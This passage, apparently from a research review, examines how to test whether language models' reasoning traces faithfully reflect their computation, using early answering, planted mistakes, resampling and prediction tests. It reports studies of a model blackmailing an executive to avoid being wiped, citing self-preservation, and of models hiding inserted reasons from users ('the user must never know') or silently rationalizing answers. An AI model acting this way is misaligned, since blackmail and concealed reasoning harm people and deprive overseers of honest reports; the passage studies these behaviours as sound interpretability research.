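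In the same study, when Jo asked the oracle which answer the model was going to give, it was right in 2 of 16 cases, even though the activations came from the words of the answer itself. When Jo asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive, the oracle was right in 11. A failed reading may therefore reflect the question rather than the state of the model.

Cox and colleagues flipped small models' answers by pushing the models' activations. They kept pushing while the model wrote its answer, so part of the effect may have come from biasing the answer's words directly. With the same methods on a reasoning model, they could read the answer from its activations with some success but could rarely change it.

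They also suggest why a model might recover from its own mistakes. If it was confident at the start and then makes an error, returning to its first answer may work better than continuing from the error. In the pencil trace, the model could have leaned towards 81 at the start, written 86 by mistake and then returned to 81.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they took a reading with the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate activations to see which word they make most likely. They checked whether the reading gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the reading barely changed. Li and colleagues interpret these steps as text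 that the model wrote after settling on its answer.

The other 38.1% of steps are not necessarily rationalization. The method tracks the correct answer even when the model gives a different one, and a trace that only mentions the correct answer among the options could count as having reached it. The agreement score also barely correlated (0.05) with a separate measure of how early models committed to an answer.

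A truncation experiment in the same study is more informative. Li and colleagues found that accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher when they cut a trace at one of these static steps than when they cut it at a random step. This suggests that the model needed little of what followed the static step. However, some difference was likely anyway, because a random cut can fall before the model has settled on an answer.

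### Harder questions and stronger models

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond suggests that models rely more on their written steps when a question is hard for them. Jia and Mu tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) by inserting an error into a step and letting the model continue, instead of cutting the trace short. With Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K (school mathematics), 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The model's ordinary accuracy fell across the same three benchmarks, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

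The kind of error mattered much less than the difficulty of the task. Altered numbers misled the model in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but 64.5% on a harder set of arithmetic problems. Among the MMLU subjects, which all use the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. Human checkers found that the automatic labels overstated the rate on BIG-Bench Hard. Their rate for a random sample was 24%, compared with 44% from the labels, but still higher than the 15% on MMLU and 0% on GSM8K.

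Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors much less often, in at most 16.8% of cases on any of the three datasets, so training matters as well as difficulty. Jia and Mu claim only that the text constrains the answer more on hard tasks. Their test can't show whether the text describes the model's computation.

The pencil problem is most like those in GSM8K, where Gemma almost always reached the right answer despite the error. Difficulty also depends on the model. Multiplying 12 by 8 is easy for any recent model, and a model stronger than Gemma would presumably need the written steps for fewer of the problems that gave Gemma trouble.

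The evidence on model size is less consistent than the 2023 results suggested. Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in the largest DeepSeek model than in the smallest, but found little difference among the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Datta and colleagues saw no consistent trend with size.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found something closer to the opposite. They slightly altered the numbers in each step, made the model answer early and measured how much the probability of the original answer changed. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect, compared with nearly 30% for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B. The results are compatible if larger models need a trace on fewer questions but write fewer steps that have little effect when they do need one, though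 nobody has tested that explanation directly.

Most of the steps with almost no effect on the answer were intermediate calculations, such as "12 × 8 = 86". A repairer is most likely to correct this kind of step.

### What an early answer can't show

An early match shows that the model could have reached its answer without the remaining steps, but it may still have used them. When Cox and colleagues asked models to spot anachronisms, deleting the reasoning changed at most 20% of each model's answers, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half. The models could usually reach the same answer without the trace, but its content still influenced them when it was present.

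A mismatch can also mislead. Cutting a trace removes computation time as well as the content of the steps. Lanham and colleagues checked whether the extra time mattered by replacing traces with rows of dots, and accuracy did not rise. This helps rule out lost computation time as the explanation for their 2023 model, but not for models trained since to reason at length. The demand for an immediate answer is also unusual. In the smaller DeepSeek models, the probes became more accurate as the trace went on but the forced answers did not, so a forced answer can miss information that the activations already contain.

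Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful, and that reasoning which changes the answer can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) provides evidence that whether reasoning changes the answer is a separate question from whether it is faithful. The researchers measured how strongly three small models favoured an answer before reasoning. Models with a strong initial preference mostly kept their answer after writing a trace. But when the initial preference was weak, the models more often gave an answer that their written reasoning did not support, which they counted as unfaithfulness.

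So the questions that an early-answering test would flag were not the ones where the answer departed from the reasoning. Wan and colleagues' definition covers only whether the text fits the answer, and a rationalization can fit the answer perfectly. Their result is still a reason not to treat an unchanged answer as a measure of unfaithfulness.

The test also needs a complete trace to compare with. In Jo's first experiment, a limit of 1,024 tokens cut off many traces before the model had answered. Reasoning at length appeared to help, because the rate of wrong recommendations was between 45% and 95%, depending on the instructions. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rate was between 85% and 100%, and the apparent benefit disappeared. Jo noticed the problem only by reading the 35 traces that had no recommendation and finding that the limit had cut off 31 of them.

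### Testing the flawed step in the pencil trace

The trace "12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 15 = 81" is short enough to test completely. An experimenter would cut it before the product and again after the 86, forcing the model to answer each time. A cut after the second step would be useless because the text already contains the answer by then. Forced answers can vary, so the experimenter should repeat each cut many times and compare how often each answer appears. The table gives the simplest outcomes.

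| Answer before the product | Answer after "12 × 8 = 86" | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 81 | The written 86 did not produce the answer |
| Another number | 81 | Writing the step may have helped, but the value 86 did not lead to 81 |
| 81 | 71 | The written error displaced an answer that the model later returned to |
| Another number | 71 | The model was following the written 86, and 81 came from somewhere else |

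The experimenter also has to record the full numerical answer. Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable next token. In a model that writes one digit at a time, that token doesn't distinguish 81 from 86, because both begin with 8. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with this problem.

If the model outputs 81 both before and after 86 is corrected to 96 in its trace, it needed neither number to produce the answer. The matching outputs don't show whether 81 came from memory, from computation before the model wrote anything, or from a hint.

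The second row is the most favourable to a repair. If the model can't answer before writing the product but says 81 after writing the wrong one, it may well have computed 96 while writing that step. The corrected trace would then describe the model's computation more accurately than the original.

All of this requires the original trace, because forcing answers from the corrected one would test a different run.

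The same test could help with the Putnam problem, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet skipped the proof. If Claude already answers that only n = 1 works before writing the invalid step, that step did not produce the answer. If it gives that answer only afterwards, the step probably contributed, and replacing it would remove part of the record of how Claude reached the answer.

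## What happens when an edited trace is given back to the model

An experimenter can also change a step in a trace, give the altered trace back to the model and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A repaired trace can be tested this way, but the result is easy to misread.

### How a rationalization can pass

Suppose the model took its answer, 81, from a colleague's remark in the prompt, and an editor later repaired the trace. An experimenter deletes the remark and gives the model the question followed by "12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 15 =". The model writes 81. When the experimenter changes 96 to 98 in both places, the model writes 83, so the new answer depends on the product written in the trace.

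This result is no evidence of where the first 81 came from. The model would presumably do the same if it had originally computed 96 and miswritten it, or had remembered 81, because any recent model can subtract 15 from a number it is given. In the notation used earlier, the experiment establishes an arrow from the corrected trace, C\*, to a new answer, A\*, but the editor wanted to explain the old answer, A. The two answers are easy to confuse because both are 81.

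A second editor might write out the other way to get 81, "80 − 15 = 65, 65 + 16 = 81", and a competent model would finish that correctly too. The two repairs describe different calculations and both pass, so passing can't show which calculation, if either, the model originally did.

Both pass because good steps give the model information. The sounder a repair is as an argument, the more reliably it will lead a model to the answer, which helps it pass what looks like a test of faithfulness.

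In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) ran a related experiment with traces that a model had written itself. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint was effective and, for each, a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint, gave the model the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, and had it finish 100 times from each point. The model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual.

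A trace that conceals the cause of an answer can therefore still lead a model to that answer. Macar and colleagues call such traces "nudged reasoning" rather than just rationalization, because the hint seems to have biased many small choices along the way. The word "Wait", for instance, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. If they are right, the original text helped produce the original answer. But someone who saw only the result of giving the trace back to the model would never learn about the professor's hint. A repaired trace can leave out the hint just as easily.

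### Planting a mistake

The usual form of this test is mistake insertion, which Lanham and colleagues introduced alongside early answering. A language model rewrites one sentence of a finished trace to contain an error. The model under test receives the original trace up to that point, followed by the wrong sentence, and writes the rest before answering. If it still gives its original answer, the researchers count that as evidence of post hoc reasoning.

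In one example, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The planted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30%, got 6%, and found that 6% was not among the answer options. It chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%. The model clearly used the planted mistake, but its final choice didn't follow from its reasoning.

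Planting a mistake in the trace changed more answers than early answering did on all eight tasks. The area over the curve, which is larger when more answers change, was 0.52 on algebra problems, compared with 0.44 for early answering. A planted mistake can mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no trace at all, which probably explains some of the difference. Chance may explain some of it too, because the model writes a new continuation each time and can reach a different answer even without a planted mistake.

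A bigger problem is that an unchanged answer is ambiguous. One model might correct the wrong product by writing "wait, 12 × 8 is 96" and go on to 81, while another might write 81 without mentioning the error. This method would count both answers as signs of post-hoc reasoning, even though the first model used the corrected number.

### Open and silent recovery

To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the continuations. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, did this by hand for three models that are now old: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. They collected correct traces for arithmetic word problems, changed a number that the answer depended on, and let the model finish. When the model still reached the right answer, they checked whether the text showed how. They called the recovery faithful if it did and unfaithful if the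 right value appeared without explanation, which roughly matches the distinction between open and silent recovery.

The table gives their results for GSM8K when they added either 1 or 101 to the correct number.

| Model | Added to the number | Open recovery (%) | Silent recovery (%) | Wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 50.7 | 28.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-4 | 101 | 81.1 | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1 | 2.7 | 65.0 | 32.3 |
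| Claude 3 Opus | 101 | 1.8 | 87.9 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 2.6 | 29.2 | 68.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 101 | 7.0 | 72.3 | 20.7 |

All three models recovered more often from the large error, which is easier to notice. But GPT-4 usually acknowledged the error when it recovered, while Claude 3 Opus almost always corrected it silently. A test that only checks whether the answer changed would make the two models look fairly similar.

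The figures for silent recovery are probably too low here. Yee and colleagues counted a recovery as faithful if the model redid the calculation or wrote the correct value straight after the error, even if it never mentioned the error. Under the definition used for the pencil trace, those recoveries are silent too.

GPT-4's recovery rate also depended on where the error appeared and whether it was repeated. On GSM8K, the model recovered from 95% of errors in numbers that had already appeared correctly, because the right value was available earlier in the trace. It recovered from 79% of errors in newly calculated numbers, but from only 26% when the wrong result appeared twice. The pencil trace is like this last case, because it contains 86 both as a result and at the start of the next step. Repetition could also make silent recovery more common. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, silent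 recoveries rose from 21% to 41% when the wrong number appeared twice, while open ones fell from 55% to 14%.

When the researchers replaced ten characters at random before the error, Claude 3 Opus's recovery rate on GSM8K rose from 70% to 99%, and nearly all of those recoveries were silent. When they instead told the model to look out for mistakes, its open recoveries rose from 3% to 16%. How a model recovers therefore depends on the surrounding text and instructions, as well as on the model and the error. These errors were all planted, and Arcuschin and colleagues found far fewer silent recoveries in traces that nobody had altered.

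Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, designed a score that credits models for openly correcting errors. They inserted a false restatement of a multiple-choice question, for example with each option shifted by one letter. A model passed if it openly rejected the restatement and kept its answer, or if it accepted the restatement and changed its answer to match. On graduate-level science questions, six open reasoning models passed 46% to 58% of the time on average.

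The wording of the inserted step made a large difference. With the options shifted, QwQ-32B passed 40% of the time when the step read like ordinary progress and 69% when it read like a second look at the problem. The same model might therefore respond differently if an editor silently replaces 86 with 96 than if the editor adds "wait, that should be 96". This is only a guess, because Xiong and colleagues inserted errors rather than corrections.

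### Altering sums in GPT-OSS-20B

All these tests assume that a model uses an edited trace the same way as an unedited one. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found evidence that it may not. They studied GPT-OSS-20B as it added two three-digit numbers, a task they chose because the model might or might not need written steps for it.

They produced 256 traces in a fixed format, modelled on the way GPT-OSS-20B usually reasons, so that only the numbers differed. For 111 + 435, the trace splits 435 into 400, 30 and 5, then adds one part at a time:

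111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546

After that, the trace gives the sum twice more, first as a conclusion and then as the number to output.

In the first experiment, Kang and colleagues changed one number in the trace and looked only at the next number the model produced. If "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that relies on the text should write 641. GPT-OSS-20B followed the altered number 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. When it only had to copy the final sum from the previous step, it copied an altered sum about half the time and otherwise wrote the original one. The researchers conclude that when it wrote the original sum, it had found the answer independently of the trace. But it could also have calculated that sum from "541 + 5", which was still in the trace.

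The model was much more likely to follow an altered number when the trace repeated it. The number 511 appears twice in the trace, as the result of one sum and the start of the next. When the researchers changed only the second copy, the model followed it 21.1% of the time. When they changed both copies to the same wrong number, the model followed it every time, even though the trace still gave the first sum as "111 + 400". The final answer never matched an altered number that appeared only in the last statement of the sum, but it did 99.2% of the time when the last two statements both gave that number.

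Repairing the pencil trace means changing both copies of 86 to 96, which leaves the text consistent. If GPT-OSS-20B handles multiplication as it handles addition, it would almost always follow the repaired trace. But it would also probably continue "12 × 8 = 86, 86 − 15 =" with 71, so a trace that continues with 81 would be unusual for this model.

In the second experiment, the model wrote the rest of the trace itself. Altering 12 positions in each trace produced 3,072 continuations. Another language model labelled all of them, and two people labelled 60.

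| What the model did after the error | Labelled by hand (%) | Labelled automatically (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3 | 66.6 |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3 | 11.7 |
| Added a step that led back to the right answer | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| Reasoned from the error but gave the right answer anyway | 13.3 | 6.0 |

Kang and colleagues treat the last two kinds of behaviour, which make up 23.3% of the hand-labelled sample, as the model justifying an answer it already had. In one case, the problem was 252 + 175, and the researchers put 500 where the trace should have had 100. The model continued with "252 + 500 − 325", which equals 427, the right sum, but nobody would add 175 that way without already knowing the answer. An editor repairing a trace does the same thing by writing a valid step to connect a bad one to a known answer. In another case, the model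 was adding 148 and 753. Its reasoning led to 601, but it gave the correct answer, 901.

An open correction looks more like real reasoning, but the researchers point out that it could also be a rationalization, because the model may notice the error only when it clashes with an answer the model already has. They also argue that none of these labels applies to the unedited trace, because the error may have led the model to reason differently than it otherwise would have.

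### How the edit changes the computation

Perhaps the model normally relies on its written steps but stops relying on them when they contain an error. Kang and colleagues tested this on the second addition, "511 + 30".

In the third experiment, the researchers left the text unchanged but replaced the activations for one number, at a single layer of the network, with activations from a problem where a different number was correct. The model mostly wrote the result that matched the replacement when the layer was anywhere from 5 to 19, but mostly wrote the original result for earlier or later layers.

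The replacements in the late layers probably came after the model had determined the next number. Those in the early layers are more informative because they act much like a change to the text. Kang and colleagues suggest that the early layers check whether a number fits its context, and that the model then relies less on a number that doesn't fit. A replacement in the middle layers would come after that check.

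In the fourth experiment, the researchers recorded the model's attention to earlier tokens on 20 other addition problems, once with correct traces and once with altered ones. They then imposed these attention patterns on the model while it read an altered trace. The table shows how often the model followed the altered number.

| Attention while reading the altered trace | Followed the altered number (%) |
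|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1 |
| Imposed from other altered traces | 14.7 |
| Imposed from correct traces | 73.3 |

The 73.3% here means that the model followed the altered number far more often when it had to use the trace as it normally uses a correct one. It is unrelated to the identical figure for open corrections. Disruption from imposing another problem's pattern is unlikely to explain the increase, because patterns from altered traces had no such effect.

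The fourth experiment suggests that the model usually uses the previous sum, but changes what it attends to when a number looks wrong. If so, the edit altered the mechanism it was supposed to measure, and the 21.1% alone would give the false impression that the model seldom uses the previous sum.

The evidence is strongest for this one addition, "511 + 30", and the pattern was weaker for most other steps. When the model only had to copy the final sum, attention patterns from correct traces made it follow the altered number less often. In the first experiment, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed altered numbers much more often than GPT-OSS-20B did. The researchers also subtracted a direction in the activations they associated with doubt. This raised the rate for "511 + 30" from 21.1% to 56.6%, but they consider the result inconclusive.

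A repair removes an error from a trace instead of adding one. If a visible error makes a model rely less on the text, correcting it may well make the model rely on the text more. The model could have ignored the 86 in the first run and used the 96 in the second. In that case, a test with the repaired trace would overstate how much the first answer depended on the written product.

### Letting the model write the edit

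An edit can also have little effect because the model would never have written it. Macar and colleagues call text on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point in the trace, and off-policy otherwise. A sentence the experimenter writes by hand is usually off-policy.

Researchers tested edited traces in a staged scenario where a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some of the model's traces end in blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter it, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences had small and unstable effects on the blackmail rate, as did sentences from other models or from the same model in another context.

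For the on-policy version, the researchers had the model continue many times from the same point and chose continuations that happened to express the intended thought. These had much larger effects than handwritten sentences and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate effects differed less, with a handwritten sentence changing the model's plan over the next line or so in 64.7% of cases and a resampled one in 67.4%. The model may often have responded to the handwritten sentence at first and then returned to its earlier plan.

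Resampling did less well in their mathematics results. Resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones, although the resampled sentences had a slightly larger effect on average. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. An editor's "12 × 8 = 96" may therefore work better than an editor's expression of doubt in the blackmail scenario.

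Resampling can also measure how much a sentence in the original trace mattered. The researchers cut the trace just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and compare the outcomes with those of runs that keep the sentence. A model may return to the same idea later, so they repeat the process until the idea no longer comes back. They call the number of rounds this takes the sentence's resilience. For a sentence S and an outcome A, its importance is then

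D_KL[p(A | the content of S never appears) ‖ p(A | S is present)]

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance was 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan. The stated motive therefore seems to have had little effect on the blackmail and looks like a rationalization, even though nobody had edited the trace. Macar and colleagues don't consider this definitive, because self-preservation could influence a model without the model writing about it. The measure also keeps only the runs in which an idea never returns, and those runs may differ from the others in other ways.

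In the pencil problem, resampling would mean cutting the original trace after "12 × 8 =" and letting the model continue several hundred times, with any hint still in the prompt. Some runs would contain 86 and others 96. Which number a run gets is random, so the two groups start out differing only in that number. If nearly all the runs with 86 ended in 71, the answer would normally follow from the written product, and the trace that reached 81 would be an exception. If most of them ended in 81, the written product would have little influence. Either way, the error would be one the model made itself. The method needs many runs, though, and even more if the model rarely writes 86.

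### Whether a model admits what it followed

Asking the model which steps it used would take much less work. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a method they call Thought Injection to test whether models answer such questions accurately. They asked for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Albert Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then added text to the model's reasoning that gave a reason for leaving that item out. Some reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as that Einstein was human and the model hated humans.

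The experiment covered 50 questions and 45,000 lists from three models. The researchers then asked why the item was missing and had another language model judge whether the reply cited the inserted reason.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item on the list, nothing inserted (%) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Item on the list, plausible reason (%) | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Item on the list, extreme reason (%) | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
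| Admitted the plausible reason (%) | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |
| Admitted the extreme reason (%) | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |

The models usually followed the inserted reasoning but seldom admitted to the extreme version of it. Many gave other reasons, such as wanting to cover more fields of science. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that "the user must never know" and then gave the user an academic explanation.

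The admission rates seem to include lists that still contained the item, where the model had nothing to admit, because Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up questions, the same as the total number of lists with an inserted reason. This would matter most for DeepSeek-R1. The instructions in the printed examples also told the model that its reasoning was private, which may have encouraged it to hide the reason. Even so, Qwen3-8B rarely left the item on the list and almost never admitted the extreme reason, so these problems can't fully explain the results.

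Handwritten text had a very large effect here, unlike in the blackmail scenario. One likely explanation is that the inserted text specified the exact change to make, and a list of great scientists has no single right answer for the model to return to. When Kang and colleagues added text, there was a right answer, and the model usually returned to it.

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces are not merely decorative, which is true of the reasoning they inserted. But the fact that an inserted step can change an answer doesn't prove that the ordinary steps produced it. Einstein was on almost every list when the researchers inserted nothing, so the model may not have needed any written reasoning to include him. The admission rates also suggest that asking the model whether it used the corrected step would be a poor way to check a repair.

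### Whether a model notices the change

A model might treat a repaired trace differently from its own work if it could tell that someone had altered the trace. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. The researchers altered half of the traces and asked the models which ones had changed. The alterations included inserting an irrelevant step, deleting the second half of the trace, and replacing the trace with one from another model.

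Without a warning that someone might have edited the trace, the models detected edits no better than chance. With a warning, they generally did only a little better. Even when the second half of the trace was missing, most results on two of the three question sets were not significantly above chance. The models detected changes in another model's trace about as well as in their own, so they don't seem to recognize their own reasoning.

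The researchers also changed a single step, told the models what kind of change it was, and asked them to locate it. On a set of difficult exam questions, the models located between 42.5% and 89.5% of irrelevant insertions, but only a few percent of paraphrased or deleted steps.

By contrast, GPT-OSS-20B openly corrected most of the planted errors in *Schrödinger's CoT*, probably because they made the trace inconsistent. A model can notice that 511 + 30 is not 641 without suspecting that anybody has edited the trace. Napa and colleagues didn't design any of their changes to create a false calculation, and a careful repair leaves no inconsistency, so a model will probably treat the repaired pencil trace as its own work. Napa and colleagues could test only open models, because the leading closed models don't let users insert reasoning. The closed models may be better at noticing edits.

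### Using the test on a repair

Giving a trace back to the model is the right way to test edit and recompute. An experimenter can change the corrected step again and see whether the new answer changes too, which shows whether the answer depends on that step.

When the answer is held fixed, the test is more useful for rejecting a repair than for confirming one. If a model reads the corrected steps and often gives a different answer, the repair probably leaves out something a reader needs. Getting the same answer is much less informative. An editor could replace Claude's invalid step in the Putnam problem with the full proof, and the model could then answer n = 1 every time. Claude might still have reached its original answer by trying a few numbers and guessing.

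The original trace can provide better evidence about the old answer. Suppose the model continues from "12 × 8 = 86" many times and usually ends at 81. If it reaches 81 only when the colleague's remark is in the prompt, the remark is the likely source of the answer, and the repaired trace gives the wrong reason. If it still reaches 81 without the remark, it must have another way to get there. It may have computed 96 or remembered the answer, and changing the written steps can't show which.

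## Whether an explanation predicts the model's other answers

A model that receives a repaired trace can follow it, so its new answer is weak evidence of how it reached the old one. A prediction test, like the one Hase and Potts used in training, avoids this problem. An observer reads the trace and predicts the model's answer to a changed question, which the model answers without seeing the trace. An editor can run the test with both the original and repaired traces, using the same changed questions, and see which trace leads to better predictions.

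In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo give advice on medical questions and explain it. People then checked whether the suggestions in each explanation reappeared in the model's advice on a similar case. Only 51% of the suggestions reappeared when the explanation came before the advice, and 59% when it came after. But when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation along with the new case, 100% reappeared. An explanation can therefore be a poor guide to what a model usually writes, even if it controls what the model writes with the explanation in its prompt.

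The medical figures are rough because the software that split the explanations into separate points was right only 57% of the time. On news summaries, where it was right 96% of the time, the explanations predicted the model's other answers much better, at 81% and 89%.

### Precision and plausibility

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) developed this test for free-form explanations in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called it counterfactual simulatability. In one example, they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It said yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said that it isn't. The explanation was reasonable and factually correct, but it would have misled the reader about GPT-4's other answers.

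For each explanation, a language model writes up to ten new questions that the explanation seems relevant to. People then decide whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implies an answer to each one. They have to follow the explanation where it applies, even if they disagree with it, and can use common sense to fill the gaps. If the explanation implies no answer, the researchers drop the question. Precision is the share of the remaining questions, Q, on which the implied answer h(x′) matches the model's actual answer y′:

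precision = (1/|Q|) Σ 1[h(x′) = y′]

On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was between 76.8% and 83.9% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Whether the models wrote the explanation before or after answering made little difference. GPT-4's precision, for example, was 81.1% when it explained first and 83.9% when it explained afterwards. This is mildly encouraging for repairs, because it suggests that an explanation written too late to influence the original answer can predict a model's answers about as well as one written before it.

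People also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. For each question, Chen and colleagues correlated plausibility with precision across four explanations, then averaged the results. The average was almost zero (0.012 for Pearson's correlation and 0.021 for Spearman's rank correlation). Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.388 and 0.376. Raters therefore agreed to some extent about which explanations were plausible, but their ratings were almost unrelated to how well the explanations predicted the model's other answers.

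This is early and direct evidence that more plausible explanations don't always make a model's other answers easier to predict. Because the raters were judging correctness and coherence, it also suggests that an explanation can be nearly sound and still not help anyone predict the model. However, the true correlation may be somewhat higher, because the precision scores were noisy. The researchers dropped about four in ten of the new questions on StrategyQA, which left roughly six per explanation, so one lucky prediction could change an explanation's precision a lot. Agreement between raters doesn't measure this noise.

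The test can detect a large difference. When Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, on questions it had answered correctly, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But repairing a trace keeps the model's answer, so the test has to distinguish between two explanations for the same answer, which is harder.

### How much an explanation adds

Precision doesn't show how well an observer would have done without the explanation. Someone who knows the model's first answer can often guess the next one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore has the observer predict each answer twice, once without the explanation and once with it. It measures the normalized simulatability gain:

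gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation removed every error, and 0 means that it made no difference to accuracy. A negative gain means that observers did better without it.

In an invented example, observers correctly predict 70% of a model's answers without an explanation, 78% with the original trace and 73% with the repaired trace. The original trace has a gain of (0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.27, and the repaired trace has a gain of (0.73 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.10. The repair removes more than half of the original gain. Someone who tested only the repaired trace would see a positive gain and might conclude that the repair had done no harm.

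The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most questions asked for a yes/no judgment about a person, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will leave. The changed question in each pair usually described another person from the same dataset who differed in at most two features, which made the changes more realistic than inserting random words. Five models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested.

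Overall, every model's explanations helped observers predict its other answers. The gains ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for a small Gemma 3 model. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, a gain of 34.7%. The gain varied more by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B's explanations made the observers less accurate, with a gain of −30.4%.

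The researchers classed between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations as "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. An explanation could count even if all five observers were already wrong before reading it, so some of these explanations may have been useless rather than misleading.

In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a clearly misleading explanation. It had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle is a respectable reason for the first choice, so an editor checking the argument might well leave the explanation unchanged. Only the second choice shows that GPT-5.2 wasn't following the principle.

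### Explanations borrowed from another model

Perhaps any text defending the model's first answer would have produced the gains, whoever wrote it. Without an explanation, the observers too often predicted that the model would change its answer. Qwen3-32B, as an observer, predicted a change in 38.8% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 20.4% when it was given the explanation.

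To find out, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family and excluded observers from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the average gains.

| Family of the model to predict | Its own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
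|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

The models' own explanations led to better predictions in every family, even when the other explanations came from stronger models.

One example involved a low-paid employee who had recently joined a company. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. The changed question gave the employee more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models disagreed. Both explanations had given plausible reasons for the original answer, but all five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly from that model's own explanation and incorrectly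 from the other model's.

The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they make decisions. A model might get this advantage by consulting its own reasoning trace when it writes the explanation, but the Gemma 3 models had an advantage without producing such traces. A model might also have stable preferences, such as giving a lot of weight to salary, that affect both its answers and its explanations. Its explanations would then predict its answers even if it had no access to the computation behind any particular answer.

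In the table, the borrowed explanations provided between 88% and 95% of the gain that the models' own explanations did, even though the models that wrote them had no access to the computation being explained. The models probably weigh much of the evidence in similar ways, and the borrowed explanations may also have corrected the observers' tendency to expect a change. A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation reports what a particular model did. The difference in gain between two explanations of the same answer is more informative.

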